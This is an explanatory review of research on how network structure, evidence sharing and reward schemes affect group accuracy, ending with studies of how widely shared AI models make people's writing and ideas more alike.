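Sociologists have long expected news to come from distant acquaintances. Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that close friends tend to know one another, and so know much the same things, while acquaintances know different people. Aral and Van Alstyne (2011), in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, pointed out that this overlooks how much people pass on. Close contacts trust each other with sensitive news, know what the other would find useful and take the time to explain complicated things. An acquaintance who hears of a good job has probably told closer friends first.

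Their example compares two people, Alex and Beth. Alex has two acquaintances, Isaac and Jake, who don't know each other. Beth has two close contacts, Kim and Lauren, who talk to each other often. Each of the four contacts knows four things. Isaac and Jake have none of these in common, while Kim and Lauren know the same four. Alex hears two things from each contact, and all four are new to him. Beth hears three from each. Kim's three are new, but each of Lauren's three has a one-in-four chance of being the one Kim left out, so Beth can expect to hear 3.75 new things in total. Alex learns slightly more here, but with small changes to the example Beth would learn more.

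| Situation | New things Alex hears | New things Beth hears |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 4 | 3.75 |
| Alex hears one thing from each contact, Beth four | 2 | 4 |
| Isaac already knows two of Jake's four things | 3 | 3.75 |
| Every contact knows twelve things instead of four | 4 | 5.25 |
| Everyone's news changes between one conversation and the next | 4 | 6 |

If two contacts know the same T things and each passes on b of them, the expected number of new things is 2b − b²/T. The term b²/T is the expected number of repeats, which shrinks as T grows. With b = 3, Beth hears an average of 2.25 repeats when her contacts know four things and 0.75 when they know twelve.

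The last three rows show the conditions that favor close contacts. Distant contacts offer less if their knowledge overlaps anyway, and frequent contact is more useful when people know about many subjects or when their news changes quickly. A roof needs repair about once in twenty years, so a roofer can rely on acquaintances to hear of work, but a stock trader needs to hear from well-informed colleagues all the time.

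### Ten months of email

Aral and Van Alstyne tested this at an executive recruiting firm. Its recruiters worked in 14 offices across the United States and relied heavily on email. The researchers collected more than 125,000 messages from 87% of eligible employees over ten months between 2002 and 2004.

They defined a recruiter's bandwidth as the number of emails received in a month divided by the number of contacts. Their main measure of network diversity was

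1 − Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ + Σₖ pᵢₖ pₖⱼ)²

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of person i's email exchanged with contact j, and the inner sum adds indirect contact with j through mutual contacts. Someone who emails four people equally scores 0.75 if those four never email each other, and 0.23 if they email each other just as often. The average recruiter scored 0.71.

To measure new information, software turned each email into a list of keyword counts and compared it with the average email in the same inbox. The more the emails differed from that average, the higher the inbox's variety. Multiplying variety by the number of emails gave the total new information.

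When a recruiter's network became more diverse by one standard deviation, bandwidth fell by 21%, which is the trade-off in the title. Diversity and bandwidth were both associated with more new information, but bandwidth much more strongly. A one-standard-deviation increase in bandwidth went with an increase of 0.35 standard deviations in total new information, compared with 0.07 for network diversity.

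That comparison is less informative than it looks, because the measure favors bandwidth. The number of emails equals bandwidth times the number of contacts, so

total new information = bandwidth × number of contacts × variety

The amount of "new information" is calculated partly from bandwidth, which is supposed to explain it. If everyone had sent each email twice, the variety of the inbox would have stayed the same, but the "new information" would have doubled. In the data, total new information correlated at 0.98 with the number of emails.

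The variety score doesn't have this flaw. With the number of emails held constant, it rose by about 0.15 standard deviations with network diversity and by 0.085 with bandwidth. So frequent contact went with slightly more varied messages, but network diversity had a larger effect.

The evidence for the three conditions has similar problems. As predicted, bandwidth was more strongly associated with total new information when contacts' knowledge was broader or changed faster, and network diversity was less strongly associated with it when contacts' knowledge overlapped. But none of the three made a significant difference to variety. Aral and Van Alstyne also weighted all three by the number of emails each contact sent, so the measures' correlations with email volume were between 0.85 and 0.97. The example of Alex and Beth is a better argument for the conditions than these results.

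Recruiters who received more new information also did better at work. An increase of one standard deviation in new information was associated with just over $2,900 more revenue per month, compared with average monthly revenue of about $21,000. Above the average amount of new information, though, further increases were associated with lower revenue, perhaps because people had more than they could use.

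The study is observational, so it can't show that the information caused the revenue. It compared each recruiter with the same recruiter in other months, which rules out explanations based on fixed traits such as ambition. But a recruiter who lands a big contract may get more email because of it, and Aral and Van Alstyne acknowledge that top performers may attract information.

### A second firm

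Aral and Dhillon tested the trade-off again in *Unpacking Novelty*, using two million emails from 232 employees of a company that translates, dubs and subtitles films and games. The emails date from 2010, and the study appeared in a journal as *What (Exactly) Is Novelty in Networks?* (2022). People with more diverse networks again had lower bandwidth, but this time network diversity had the stronger association with total new information, at 0.28 standard deviations compared with 0.09 for bandwidth.

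The new measure probably explains much of the reversal. Aral and Dhillon calculated the total from the mix of topics each contact wrote about, and discounted whatever several contacts had in common. This removes the problem of duplicate emails, but their total correlated at 0.99 with the number of contacts. The first study's total was close to a count of emails and the second's was close to a count of contacts, which may be why frequent contact mattered more in the first study and diverse networks mattered more in the second. When Aral and Dhillon controlled for the number of contacts, network diversity no longer made a significant difference to the total, and bandwidth made only a tiny difference.

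Their results for individual relationships are more useful. Contacts who wrote often covered more topics and supplied more new information, while those who wrote rarely covered fewer topics, but ones less like what anyone else was writing about. The last effect was small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The results still suggest that close colleagues are better for keeping up with many subjects, and outsiders for hearing what one's own circle has missed.

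Both studies measured what reached each person's inbox, so they can't show whether the firm as a whole knew more or whether its employees drew better conclusions from what they knew.

### Sixteen people and a terrorist plot

Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, measured both the facts groups found and the conclusions they drew. Groups of 16 had 25 minutes to work out who was planning a fictional terrorist attack, what the target was, and where and when it would happen. Each puzzle had 69 to 83 clues, some useless or misleading. It typically took about five clues to establish one part of the answer.

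Once a minute, players could search for clues by keyword. They could send clues to their neighbors in the network, add comments, enter their own answers and look up their neighbors' answers. Players earned money for every minute they had a correct answer entered, but nobody told them which answers were correct.

The four networks differed mainly in clustering, the share of possible links among a person's contacts that exist. Two networks consisted of four cliques of four people, with a few links between the cliques. In the third, the experimenters moved some links out of the cliques to create shortcuts across the network. The fourth was a ring. The table shows estimates for first-time players on one of the three puzzles, from a statistical model of 51 runs.

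| Network | Clustering | Times the group found each clue | Different answers entered | Group's earnings per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliques, loosely joined | 0.67 | 4.0 | 35 | $3.92 |
| Cliques in a hierarchy | 0.73 | 4.1 | 36 | $3.66 |
| Cliques with shortcuts | 0.30 | 4.2 | 41 | $3.56 |
| Ring | 0 | 4.8 | 41 | $3.26 |

In each of the last three columns, the loosely joined cliques differed significantly from the ring and the network with shortcuts, but not significantly from the hierarchy.

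People in cliques didn't search more than people in the network with shortcuts, but they repeated one another's searches less. When a player sends a clue to three people in the same clique, all four can assume the others have it and look for different things next. If the three don't know one another, two of them may well follow up the clue with the same search. Part of this coordination was automatic because the search tool never showed players a clue they already had, so an ordinary search engine would help less.

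The same awareness reduced the number of different theories. Everyone in a clique could look up the same few answers, and players in more clustered positions copied their neighbors' answers more often. Among players who copied, those in clustered positions were more likely to copy wrong answers.

The cleanest comparison is between the loosely joined cliques and the cliques with shortcuts, because they had almost the same number of links. The ring had far fewer, so its poor results may have little to do with clustering. The loosely joined cliques found each clue about 5% fewer times than the cliques with shortcuts and entered about 15% fewer different answers. They also earned 10% more, although it is unclear how much of that came from better searching. Players in the cliques with shortcuts shared the fewest clues.

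Having fewer theories may not have hurt groups much in this task. Each question had one right answer, and a player with enough clues could work it out. A group that found the answer early had no reason to enter more wrong ones, so success could partly explain the low number of theories. Players did copy wrong answers, which suggests that some of the lost variety mattered, but a puzzle with less conclusive clues would be a better test.

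### When the first clues point to the wrong person

In that puzzle, players could search all the clues from the start. In *Network Centralization and Collective Adaptability to a Shifting Environment*, Bernstein, Shore and Jang (2023) released the clues in stages, so that groups would first agree on a wrong answer and then have to abandon it. They put 1,620 people into groups of nine and gave each group 15 minutes to solve a murder mystery. The clues in the first five minutes pointed to an innocent suspect. The next batch was enough to identify the real culprit, and after ten minutes everyone received a clue that cleared the innocent suspect.

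The working paper *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* reports how many players in each group had the right answer at the end. There were 30 groups for each network. The row for no contact comes from 90 artificial groups of players who had received nothing from anyone.

| Network | Average number right, out of nine | Median |
|---|---|---|
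| One hub linked to eight others | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Central group linked to outer members | 4.4 | 4 |
| Same, but information flows mostly inward | 4.0 | 4 |
| Everyone linked | 3.5 | 1 |
| Three cliques of three, joined | 3.2 | 3 |
| No contact | 3.2 | 3 |
| Central group, but information flows mostly outward | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The fully linked groups tended either to do very well or to fail almost completely. In half of them, at most one player finished with the right answer. Having a hub helped mainly by preventing the worst failures. Hub groups did better on average, but that difference was only borderline significant (p < 0.1), while the weaker hub groups did clearly better than the weaker fully linked groups (p < 0.01).

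Limited contact among the outer members protected them from the early mistake. In the last five minutes, players whose eight neighbors all agreed had the same answer as those neighbors at least 85% of the time, while players who could see only one neighbor matched that neighbor about 55% of the time. So when the new clues came out, some outer members changed their minds even though the hub hadn't.

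The hub could see all these different answers. Hubs that got the right answer tended to be the third in their group to do so, after two of the outer members. Once the hub had switched to the right answer, 64% of the outer members who were still wrong went on to get it right, compared with 29% when the hub hadn't switched.

The one-way networks test the explanation for those percentages. When information flowed mostly outward, people in the central group saw little of what the others were thinking, and 32% of them finished with the right answer, compared with 57% of the hubs. When it flowed mostly inward, 49% of the central group got it right, but the correct answer did not spread easily to the others.

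### Why hubs did better here than in estimation

Hubs didn't reliably help in Becker and colleagues' estimation experiment, where the person at the hub saw only the average of the others' guesses and couldn't pick out the good ones. In the murder mystery, the person at the hub saw the answers separately and could check them against the clues.

The detective puzzle also differs from estimation tasks, where averaging can cancel out people's errors. Players can't average suspects, so once one of them has found the culprit, the group needs someone who can recognise the answer and pass it on.

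A hub therefore helps if the person in that position can recognise a better answer than their own and is willing to adopt it. This was probably easier in the experiment than in an office, because Bernstein and colleagues chose the hubs at random. A manager may have more experience than a randomly chosen player but also more reason to defend an earlier decision, and subordinates may be reluctant to disagree.

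### Sharing evidence and sharing conclusions

Cliques did best in the terrorist puzzle, but in the murder mystery they did no better than people with no contact. This may be because the first task mainly required finding enough facts, while the second required giving up a conclusion that nearly everyone had accepted. If so, close contact helps groups by spreading evidence but harms them when it spreads conclusions too early. But the experiments also differed in group size, time limit and participants, and these differences could also explain the results.

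There is good reason to expect this difference. Suppose three colleagues have read the same report and each tells you that a recession is coming. You may take this as three separate warnings. If they send you the report instead, you can see that they all relied on one source, and you may notice something they missed. Shore and colleagues recommend that people gathering information share their raw findings widely and keep their working theories to themselves.

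But they didn't test that advice. In both detective experiments, the same links carried clues and answers. Players in the terrorist puzzle added comments to 63% of the clues they shared, so they often passed on interpretations along with facts. The email studies can't separate the two either, because their software recorded each message's topics but not whether it contained facts or opinions.

Sharing evidence without hinting at a conclusion may also be hard, because people look for facts that their theories suggest are relevant. Shore and colleagues point out that a team looking for a better coating for electronics is unlikely to research the sugar content of fruit. Similarly, a detective who sends only clues about the gardener hints that the gardener is guilty.

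There is experimental evidence that the same communication links can help a group find facts but also narrow its range of theories. Experiments have not yet shown that a group can get the first effect without the second. To test this directly in real people, researchers could give every group the same network and puzzle, then let some groups share only clues, some only answers, and some both. Whether ideal reasoners could safely share all their evidence is a separate question.

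## Ideal reasoners who share everything

Sharing more can make a group do worse even when its members reason ideally, though only under certain conditions. Philosophers and economists have found this by simulating agents who are honest, update their beliefs by the rules of probability, and show one another their evidence as well as their conclusions. The simulations exclude the human tendencies to copy each other, defer to confident colleagues and cling to first impressions, which might explain all the harm in the experiments described so far.

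### What free evidence is worth to one person

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before making a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose a doctor has one patient to treat. The old treatment cures 50% of patients. The new one cures either 70% or 30%, and the doctor thinks there is a 40% chance that it cures 70%. Its expected cure rate is then 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%, so the doctor would choose the old treatment. Now a colleague offers to report whether the new treatment cured one earlier patient. There is a 46% chance that it did, which would raise the new treatment's expected cure rate to 54% and persuade the doctor to switch. Otherwise the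 doctor would stay with the old treatment. Hearing the report before choosing raises the chance of curing the doctor's own patient from 50% to 52%.

In general, if e stands for each possible result and P(e) for its probability,

Σ P(e) × (value of the best choice after e) ≥ value of the best choice without looking

The doctor could always ignore the report and get 50%, so having it can only help on average. It may still mislead the doctor in a particular case.

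Philosophers dispute how widely the proof's premises hold. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, argues that the general claim is false because of what it presupposes, and *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the claim doesn't extend to people whose probabilities are imprecise. For groups, the important premise is that looking at the evidence changes nothing else that matters. This premise fails in a research community, because what a doctor learns today affects which treatment the doctor tries tomorrow, and therefore what everyone else can learn from tomorrow's patients.

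### Four researchers and two bad results

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D. They understand the old treatment well, so using it teaches them nothing about the new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 respectively. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only C and D try the new one. The new treatment is better, but each trial of it still has a 40% chance of a discouraging result, compared with 60% if it were worse.

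Both trials turn out badly, which happens 16% of the time. Each bad result multiplies a researcher's odds in favor of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The table compares a fully linked group with a ring in which A and B sit between C and D.

| Researcher | Belief before | After, fully linked | After, in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
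| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

In the fully linked group, everyone falls below 0.5 and uses the old treatment from then on. Nobody tests the new one again, so they never discover their mistake. In the ring, D doesn't see C's bad result, stays at 0.56 and tries the new treatment again. D then has at least a one-in-three chance of never giving up on it. Good results from D could persuade B to return to the new treatment, and B's good results could then persuade C. But if C and D sat next to each other, both would see both results and the ring would fail too.

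D's change of mind in the fully linked group was reasonable. If D had only one more patient, switching would be the right choice, as Good's argument implies. But D did not consider that the next trial would also have informed the other three. A planner in charge of all four could look at every result and still tell D not to switch, so extra information would not hurt the planner. Zollman notes that passive observers would also avoid the trap, because evidence about the new treatment could keep arriving whatever they believed.

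### Rings, wheels and fully linked groups

Zollman's simulations use a more general model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later reran the simulations, and *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) gives the details. The old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the simulated researchers know only that the new one works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. They start with random beliefs. In each round, those who favor the new treatment try it 1,000 times, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and their neighbors'. A run ends when everyone has returned to the old treatment or everyone is more than 99.99% sure of the new one.

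Zollman ran each network 10,000 times. The ring found the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel (here, a ring with one member linked to everyone) and then the fully linked group. The fully linked group was the fastest, and the ring was the slowest. Among all possible networks of six researchers, success rates ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, and the average time to success ranged from roughly 200 to 1,400 rounds.

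Density predicted success in these six-person networks better than any other common network measure. Success did not depend on how unevenly the links were distributed, so hubs were not the problem here, although they were in estimation. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any one link would have split the group in two.

Members of a fully linked group all see the same evidence, so the group gives up on the new treatment exactly when its most optimistic member does. If the new treatment is better and that member starts with confidence x, the chance that the evidence lowers this confidence below one half is at most (1 − x)/x. The most optimistic member of a larger group tends to start with more confidence, which lowers this limit. Averaged over random starting beliefs, the chance that the group fails is at most about 19% for six researchers, 11% for ten and 1% for a hundred.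 In a ring, optimists in different places see different results, so one unlucky run is less likely to discourage them all.

### Only on hard problems

Zollman wrote that the ring, the wheel and the fully linked group ranked in the same order however much the two treatments differed. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse, but for most settings they found no difference between the ring and the fully linked group. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and zero when it worked 52.5%.

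The reason is that misleading results quickly become rare. About five of the ten researchers start out testing the new treatment. The table shows how often 1,000 trials of that treatment would produce fewer than 500 successes, and how often the pooled results of five researchers would be misleading.

| New treatment's success rate | One researcher misled | Five researchers' pooled results misleading |
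|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | 44% |
| 51% | 25% | 8% |
| 52.5% | 5% | 0.02% |

Larger groups also gain less from a ring. With a hundred researchers and a success rate of 50.1%, the ring succeeded in 100% of runs and the fully linked group in 99.12%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the fully linked group took 20. Few research communities would wait about a hundred times as long to avoid a failure rate below 1%.

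In these cases, the mistake also does little harm per patient. A doctor who wrongly keeps a treatment that works 50% of the time instead of 50.1% cures one fewer patient in a thousand. But Rosenstock and colleagues found that the ring's advantage grew when researchers ran fewer trials per round. Rare diseases and expensive experiments may therefore create the trap even when one treatment is clearly better, as in the example with four researchers. Rosenstock and colleagues say they don't know which real communities resemble the model, and conclude that we should be less confident that the effect is common.

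In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, Gao and Bai (2025) studied hiring decisions with networks of Bayesian learners, AI-driven agents and human participants. In all three, using information from others made decisions more efficient when one option was best. But Gao and Bai argue that the same rational process can also create bias.

### Stubborn and curious researchers

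Rosenstock and colleagues point out that removing links is an odd remedy for a shortage of evidence, because it gives each researcher even less. They think stubborn researchers are a better remedy. Suppose D had started out 90% confident instead of 66%. After the two bad results, D would still be 80% confident and would keep testing, and everyone could see the new results. In the fully linked group, this change lowers the chance that the four ever abandon the better treatment from 44% to 9%.

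Zollman made the same point in a second model, published in 2010, in which researchers with more extreme starting beliefs needed more evidence to change their minds. Either stubbornness or sparse links could keep both treatments under study long enough. Combining stubbornness with sparse links worked less well than either alone because the disagreement lasted too long, according to a passage from the paper in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the idea to errors in communication, which can also delay agreement.

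However, a stubborn D would also take longer to abandon a treatment that really was worse. Agents could instead be curious. In a 2016 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, they sometimes tried the option that looked worse. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran it, the ring did better than the fully linked group if agents did this 5% of the time, but worse if they did it 35% of the time. As in the other model, both differences shrank when the better option was easier to recognise.

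### Agents who mostly talk to those who agree

In Zollman's models, sharing can stop researchers from collecting evidence. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) removes that problem by giving agents all their evidence at the start. Sharing can still do harm in this model, because agents' beliefs affect whom they talk to and what they pass on.

A hundred agents try to work out which of two claims, A or B, is true. The true claim is A. Each agent starts with one piece of evidence that supports either A or B. The evidence has a known quality, which is the probability that it supports the true claim. Quality averages 0.59, so a sizeable minority of agents start out believing B.

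Communication capacity, k, is the number of pieces of evidence an agent can receive in one exchange. The sender passes on its best evidence for each claim, with the number of pieces proportional to its belief in that claim. If k is 10 and the sender is 80% sure of A, it sends up to eight pieces for A and two for B. The receiver then updates by Bayes' rule on each piece it didn't already have.

Homophily, h, is the tendency to talk to like-minded agents, measured on a scale from 0 to 10. The similarity of two agents is 1 minus the difference between their beliefs, and the chance of choosing a partner is proportional to similarity raised to the power h. Suppose an agent that is 70% sure of A could talk to another that is 70% sure or to one that is 20% sure. The similarities are 1 and 0.5. At h = 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either. At h = 1, it is twice as likely to choose the like-minded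 one, and at h = 10, it is 1,024 times as likely.

In sample runs, agents converged on the truth when capacity was high and homophily was low. When both were high, the population split into two confident camps, and its beliefs were less accurate than under any other combination. When capacity was low, results were moderate regardless of homophily.

Large exchanges can be dangerous because they can make mistaken agents very certain. Suppose every piece of evidence has a quality of 0.6, with 60 pieces supporting A and 40 supporting B. An agent that sees all of them should favor A by about 3,300 to 1. An agent that sees only the 40 pieces for B will favor B by about 11 million to 1, and would need 41 pieces for A to change its mind. If it had seen only three pieces for B, it would be 77% sure of B, and four pieces for A would change its mind. Limited exchange leaves mistaken agents less certain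 and similar enough to the majority to keep meeting its members.

Stein and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of the possible improvement each agent achieved. An agent that goes from 40% to 70% confidence in the truth has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, so it scores 0.5. The table shows, in standard deviations, the effects on average scores in 70,000 runs. The interaction is how much the effect of capacity changes when homophily rises by one standard deviation.

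| Agents | Effect of capacity | Effect of homophily | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initially right | 0.26 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| Initially wrong | 0.17 | −0.47 | −0.17 |
| Everyone | 0.22 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

On average, greater capacity helped both groups. The coefficients imply that it stopped helping the initially wrong agents when homophily was one standard deviation above average, and stopped helping the population as a whole at about 1.4 standard deviations above. These thresholds are rough because they assume linear effects. Even under the worst conditions, the population usually ended up with more accurate beliefs than it started with.

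The pattern held when agents could broadcast to many others at once and when they shared only evidence for their own side. It was weaker with higher-quality evidence, much as the ring's advantage disappeared on easier problems.

The agents are ideal only in that they weigh each piece of evidence correctly, but they don't consider why they received it. A more careful reasoner would realise that a like-minded partner sends an unrepresentative sample, because it chooses evidence that fits its own beliefs. Forty pieces of evidence for B would then be less convincing. The model therefore shows that agents can be misled even when they update correctly on each piece of evidence, but it doesn't show that they would be misled if they also allowed for this selection.

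Stein and colleagues recommend considering limits on information flow when designing social media. Their results better support reducing homophily, which did more harm than capacity did good and made high capacity dangerous. Limits can also backfire if people still see one another's choices. *Rational groupthink* examines rational agents who each get private evidence but see only one another's choices. When the evidence is normally distributed, a group of any size learns more slowly this way than four agents who share their evidence.

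### Paying people to improve the group's answer

A researcher who keeps testing an unpopular treatment takes a risk that benefits everyone else. The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggested that rewards could encourage scientists to take such risks. Zollman objected that rewards would lead scientists to work on theories they believe are wrong, whereas in a sparse network they can work on the theory they think is best.

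Paying people for their own accuracy can make the problem worse. In the model in *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022), rational agents who choose in turn and earn money for being right tend to follow earlier choices. As in Frey and van de Rijt's experiments, this makes individuals more accurate but majorities less so, even though the agents have no irrational wish to conform. Paying less for popular choices makes majorities more accurate and individuals slightly less so. Markets similarly pay less for popular choices, but *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (2016) reports that market-style rewards still led to herding in a different model.

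In 2025, Wang, Su, Wang and Plotkin proposed a reward that depends on the group's error. Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, give the formula:

reward = own opinion × (truth − group's prediction)

People earn money when their opinion moves the group's prediction toward the truth, even if the opinion itself is far off. For example, if the truth is 10 and the group predicts 7, someone whose opinion was 4 earns 12, and someone whose opinion was −2 loses 6.

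Suppose a shop's sales differ from normal by the sum of a weather effect, with a variance of 4, and an unrelated price effect, with a variance of 1. Each forecaster can study only one of them. If forecasters are paid for their own accuracy, they all study the weather, because it matters more, and the group always misses the price effect. Under the new formula, forecasters who study the weather earn nothing on average, because the group's remaining error has nothing to do with the weather. Those who study prices earn money, so others copy them. The group's average is perfect when half the forecasters study the weather, half study prices, and each reports twice the effect they found.

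| Arrangement | Average squared individual error | Variance of opinions | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone studies the weather | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half study each effect and report twice its size | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The individual forecasts are five times worse by this measure, but their errors cancel exactly. Rewarding individual accuracy would therefore move the group away from its best arrangement. In practice, though, the formula requires somebody to find out the truth after each round, and anyone who reads a single forecast without averaging it with the others will be misled.

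The 2025 result covers only problems in which effects add up. They don't add up when, for example, a drug helps young men and old women but harms everyone else, because neither age nor sex is informative by itself. Wang and colleagues prove that a single vote can't solve such problems in their model, whatever the reward. Their simulated populations of about 10,000 solved them by voting in groups and then combining the groups' verdicts. Members were rewarded only if their opinion could have changed their group's verdict, and they copied only people in their own group. An intermediate number of groups worked best. On a problem with six factors, the highest accuracy was 57% with two layers of voting, 87% with three and 90% with four.

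Experiments with people also suggest that rewards matter. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019), people estimated quantities for either an individual or a group reward. Seeing others' answers reduced the wisdom of the crowd by an amount that depended on the reward. People who earned money for their own accuracy moved towards the group's average. In *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups* (Deffner, Mezey and colleagues, 2024), people also relied less on social information when they had a collective incentive. A group bonus is easier to use than Wang and colleagues' formula, but in a large group it gives each member little reason to disagree with the others.

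## People who write, search and deliberate through the same AI

In the experiments so far, researchers could map who saw whose guess, route or clue. AI changes human discussion in two ways that are harder to map. Many people who never meet may ask the same model for ideas, facts or wording. An AI may also summarise or pass on what people say to each other.

### A model that everyone consults

Network researchers could treat a shared AI as a hub linked to everyone who uses it. This interpretation needs testing, because a chatbot differs from a person at the center of a star-shaped network. Its users ask different questions, get answers that vary from one request to the next, and keep talking to other people.

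If the interpretation is right, a shared model could make each person more accurate but the group less accurate. Suppose a hundred people estimate a number. Their errors are independent and average zero, and each person's expected squared error is 1. An AI's expected squared error is only 0.25, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. Each person then averages their own estimate with the AI's.

| Who consults what | Expected squared error of one person | Expected squared error of the group's average |
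|---|---|---|
| Nobody consults an AI | 1 | 0.01 |
| Everyone consults the same AI | 0.31 | 0.065 |
| Everyone consults a different AI, with unrelated errors | 0.31 | 0.003 |

With one shared AI, each person's error falls by more than two thirds, but the error of the average becomes 6.5 times as large. The AI's mistake is in every answer, so averaging doesn't cancel it. People's errors now have a correlation of 0.2, so the hundred people count as only about 4.8 independent ones, as in the first section's example.

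Repeated use could make this worse. Under the updating rule that Becker and colleagues used for estimates, a hub that never revises its answer eventually gets all the influence. Real AI models do change, because companies retrain them, partly on what people write. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) models this feedback loop. People average their neighbors' beliefs and give some weight to a signal that an AI produces from the population's beliefs. The AI's first signal reflects only the people whose beliefs carry weight in its training, and its later signals draw on beliefs that it helped to shape.

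According to Hemmatian and colleagues, the most replicated finding about networks without AI is that connected groups consistently reach consensus, but the consensus is reliable only if influence is spread widely enough. A model that millions of people consult could concentrate influence more than any columnist or manager.

If a shared model acts as a hub, people who use it should resemble one another more than people who don't, even if they never meet, and they should resemble the AI. Switching to another company's model should reduce the resemblance only if the two models differ. When the AI is wrong, its users should tend to be wrong too.

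### Better stories that are more alike

An early experiment provides evidence on the first two of these predictions. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. About a third worked without AI, a third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Of those who could ask for ideas, 88% asked for at least one. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help from AI.

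Writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than writers without AI. Usefulness here meant how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a book. People who had done poorly on an earlier creativity test gained the most, and those who had done best gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. They compared each story with the average of the others written under the same conditions. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Each increase was about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories. Stories by writers with access were also about 5% closer to the AI's ideas.

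The writers didn't see one another's work, so contact between them can't explain why their stories grew more alike, but a shared source of ideas can. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, much as Mason did for copying. Each writer does better by asking the AI for an idea, but readers get a narrower choice of stories.

One experiment with very short stories is limited evidence, but later work found a similar effect. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effects from 19 studies and found that AI use was associated with a small but significant rise in the similarity of people's ideas. Publication bias didn't explain the rise. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from AI-assisted work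 would be higher than a random score from unassisted work about 59% of the time. That difference is too small to notice when comparing two texts, but it could add up across millions of users.

The effect was stronger when a task limited what ideas could be about than in open-ended tests of creativity. This is a little worrying, since most paid work has a brief. The effect also appeared outside the laboratory. In PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, de Rooij and Biskjaer compare it to fixation, the well-known tendency of examples to narrow people's later ideas. On that view, an AI's suggestions act like any other examples, and a magazine article would have a similar effect if everyone read it just before starting work. The difference is that more people now see similar examples at the same time.

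### Different models, similar answers

Perhaps GPT-4 has a limited repertoire, and variety would return if people used different models. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) tested this by giving three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. Their main comparison used seven of the models, each from a different company. The table shows the average difference in meaning between two respondents' answers, where 0 means no difference.

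| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| List unusual uses for an object, such as a fork | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Write a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the last | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| List ten words that are as unrelated as possible | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, but their answers tended to resemble one another. The gap in variety between people and models narrowed to 0.85 versus 0.71 when Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers, to remove differences in phrasing. Five of Meta's Llama models, tested separately, differed from one another about as much as models from different companies did, so switching companies would have added little variety.

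This is evidence against the hopeful last row of the table of estimates, in which everyone consults an AI with unrelated errors. It isn't conclusive, because answers to a creativity test can be alike without being wrong. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and all received the same bare instructions. Real users add their own circumstances and reject suggestions they don't like, so they may end up less alike than the models they consult.

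### Wording, claims and mistakes

Texts can resemble one another in wording, ideas or mistakes. It matters which, because a hundred reports in the same polished style may still contain different findings.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examined writing style using over 880,000 texts. In one test, three models polished 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of scientific papers from before ChatGPT's release. The meaning hardly changed, with 87% of the similarity scores between an original and its new version above 0.95. But the variance of writing complexity fell by 21–50% across datasets and models. There were exceptions, such as when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts and the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

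Software was also less accurate at guessing writers' age, politics or personality from texts polished with AI, and it more often classified them as older, male and politically liberal. This may protect privacy, but it also makes it harder for readers to tell whether comments come from different kinds of people.

Sourati and colleagues looked for the same trend in everyday writing. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the variance of writing complexity declined in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts, although it had already been falling in the abstracts. In the stories and abstracts, the amount of AI-written text predicted later changes in variance. The evidence for Reddit is weak because the test used lags of up to 20 months, so it had to fit about forty coefficients to about sixty months of data.

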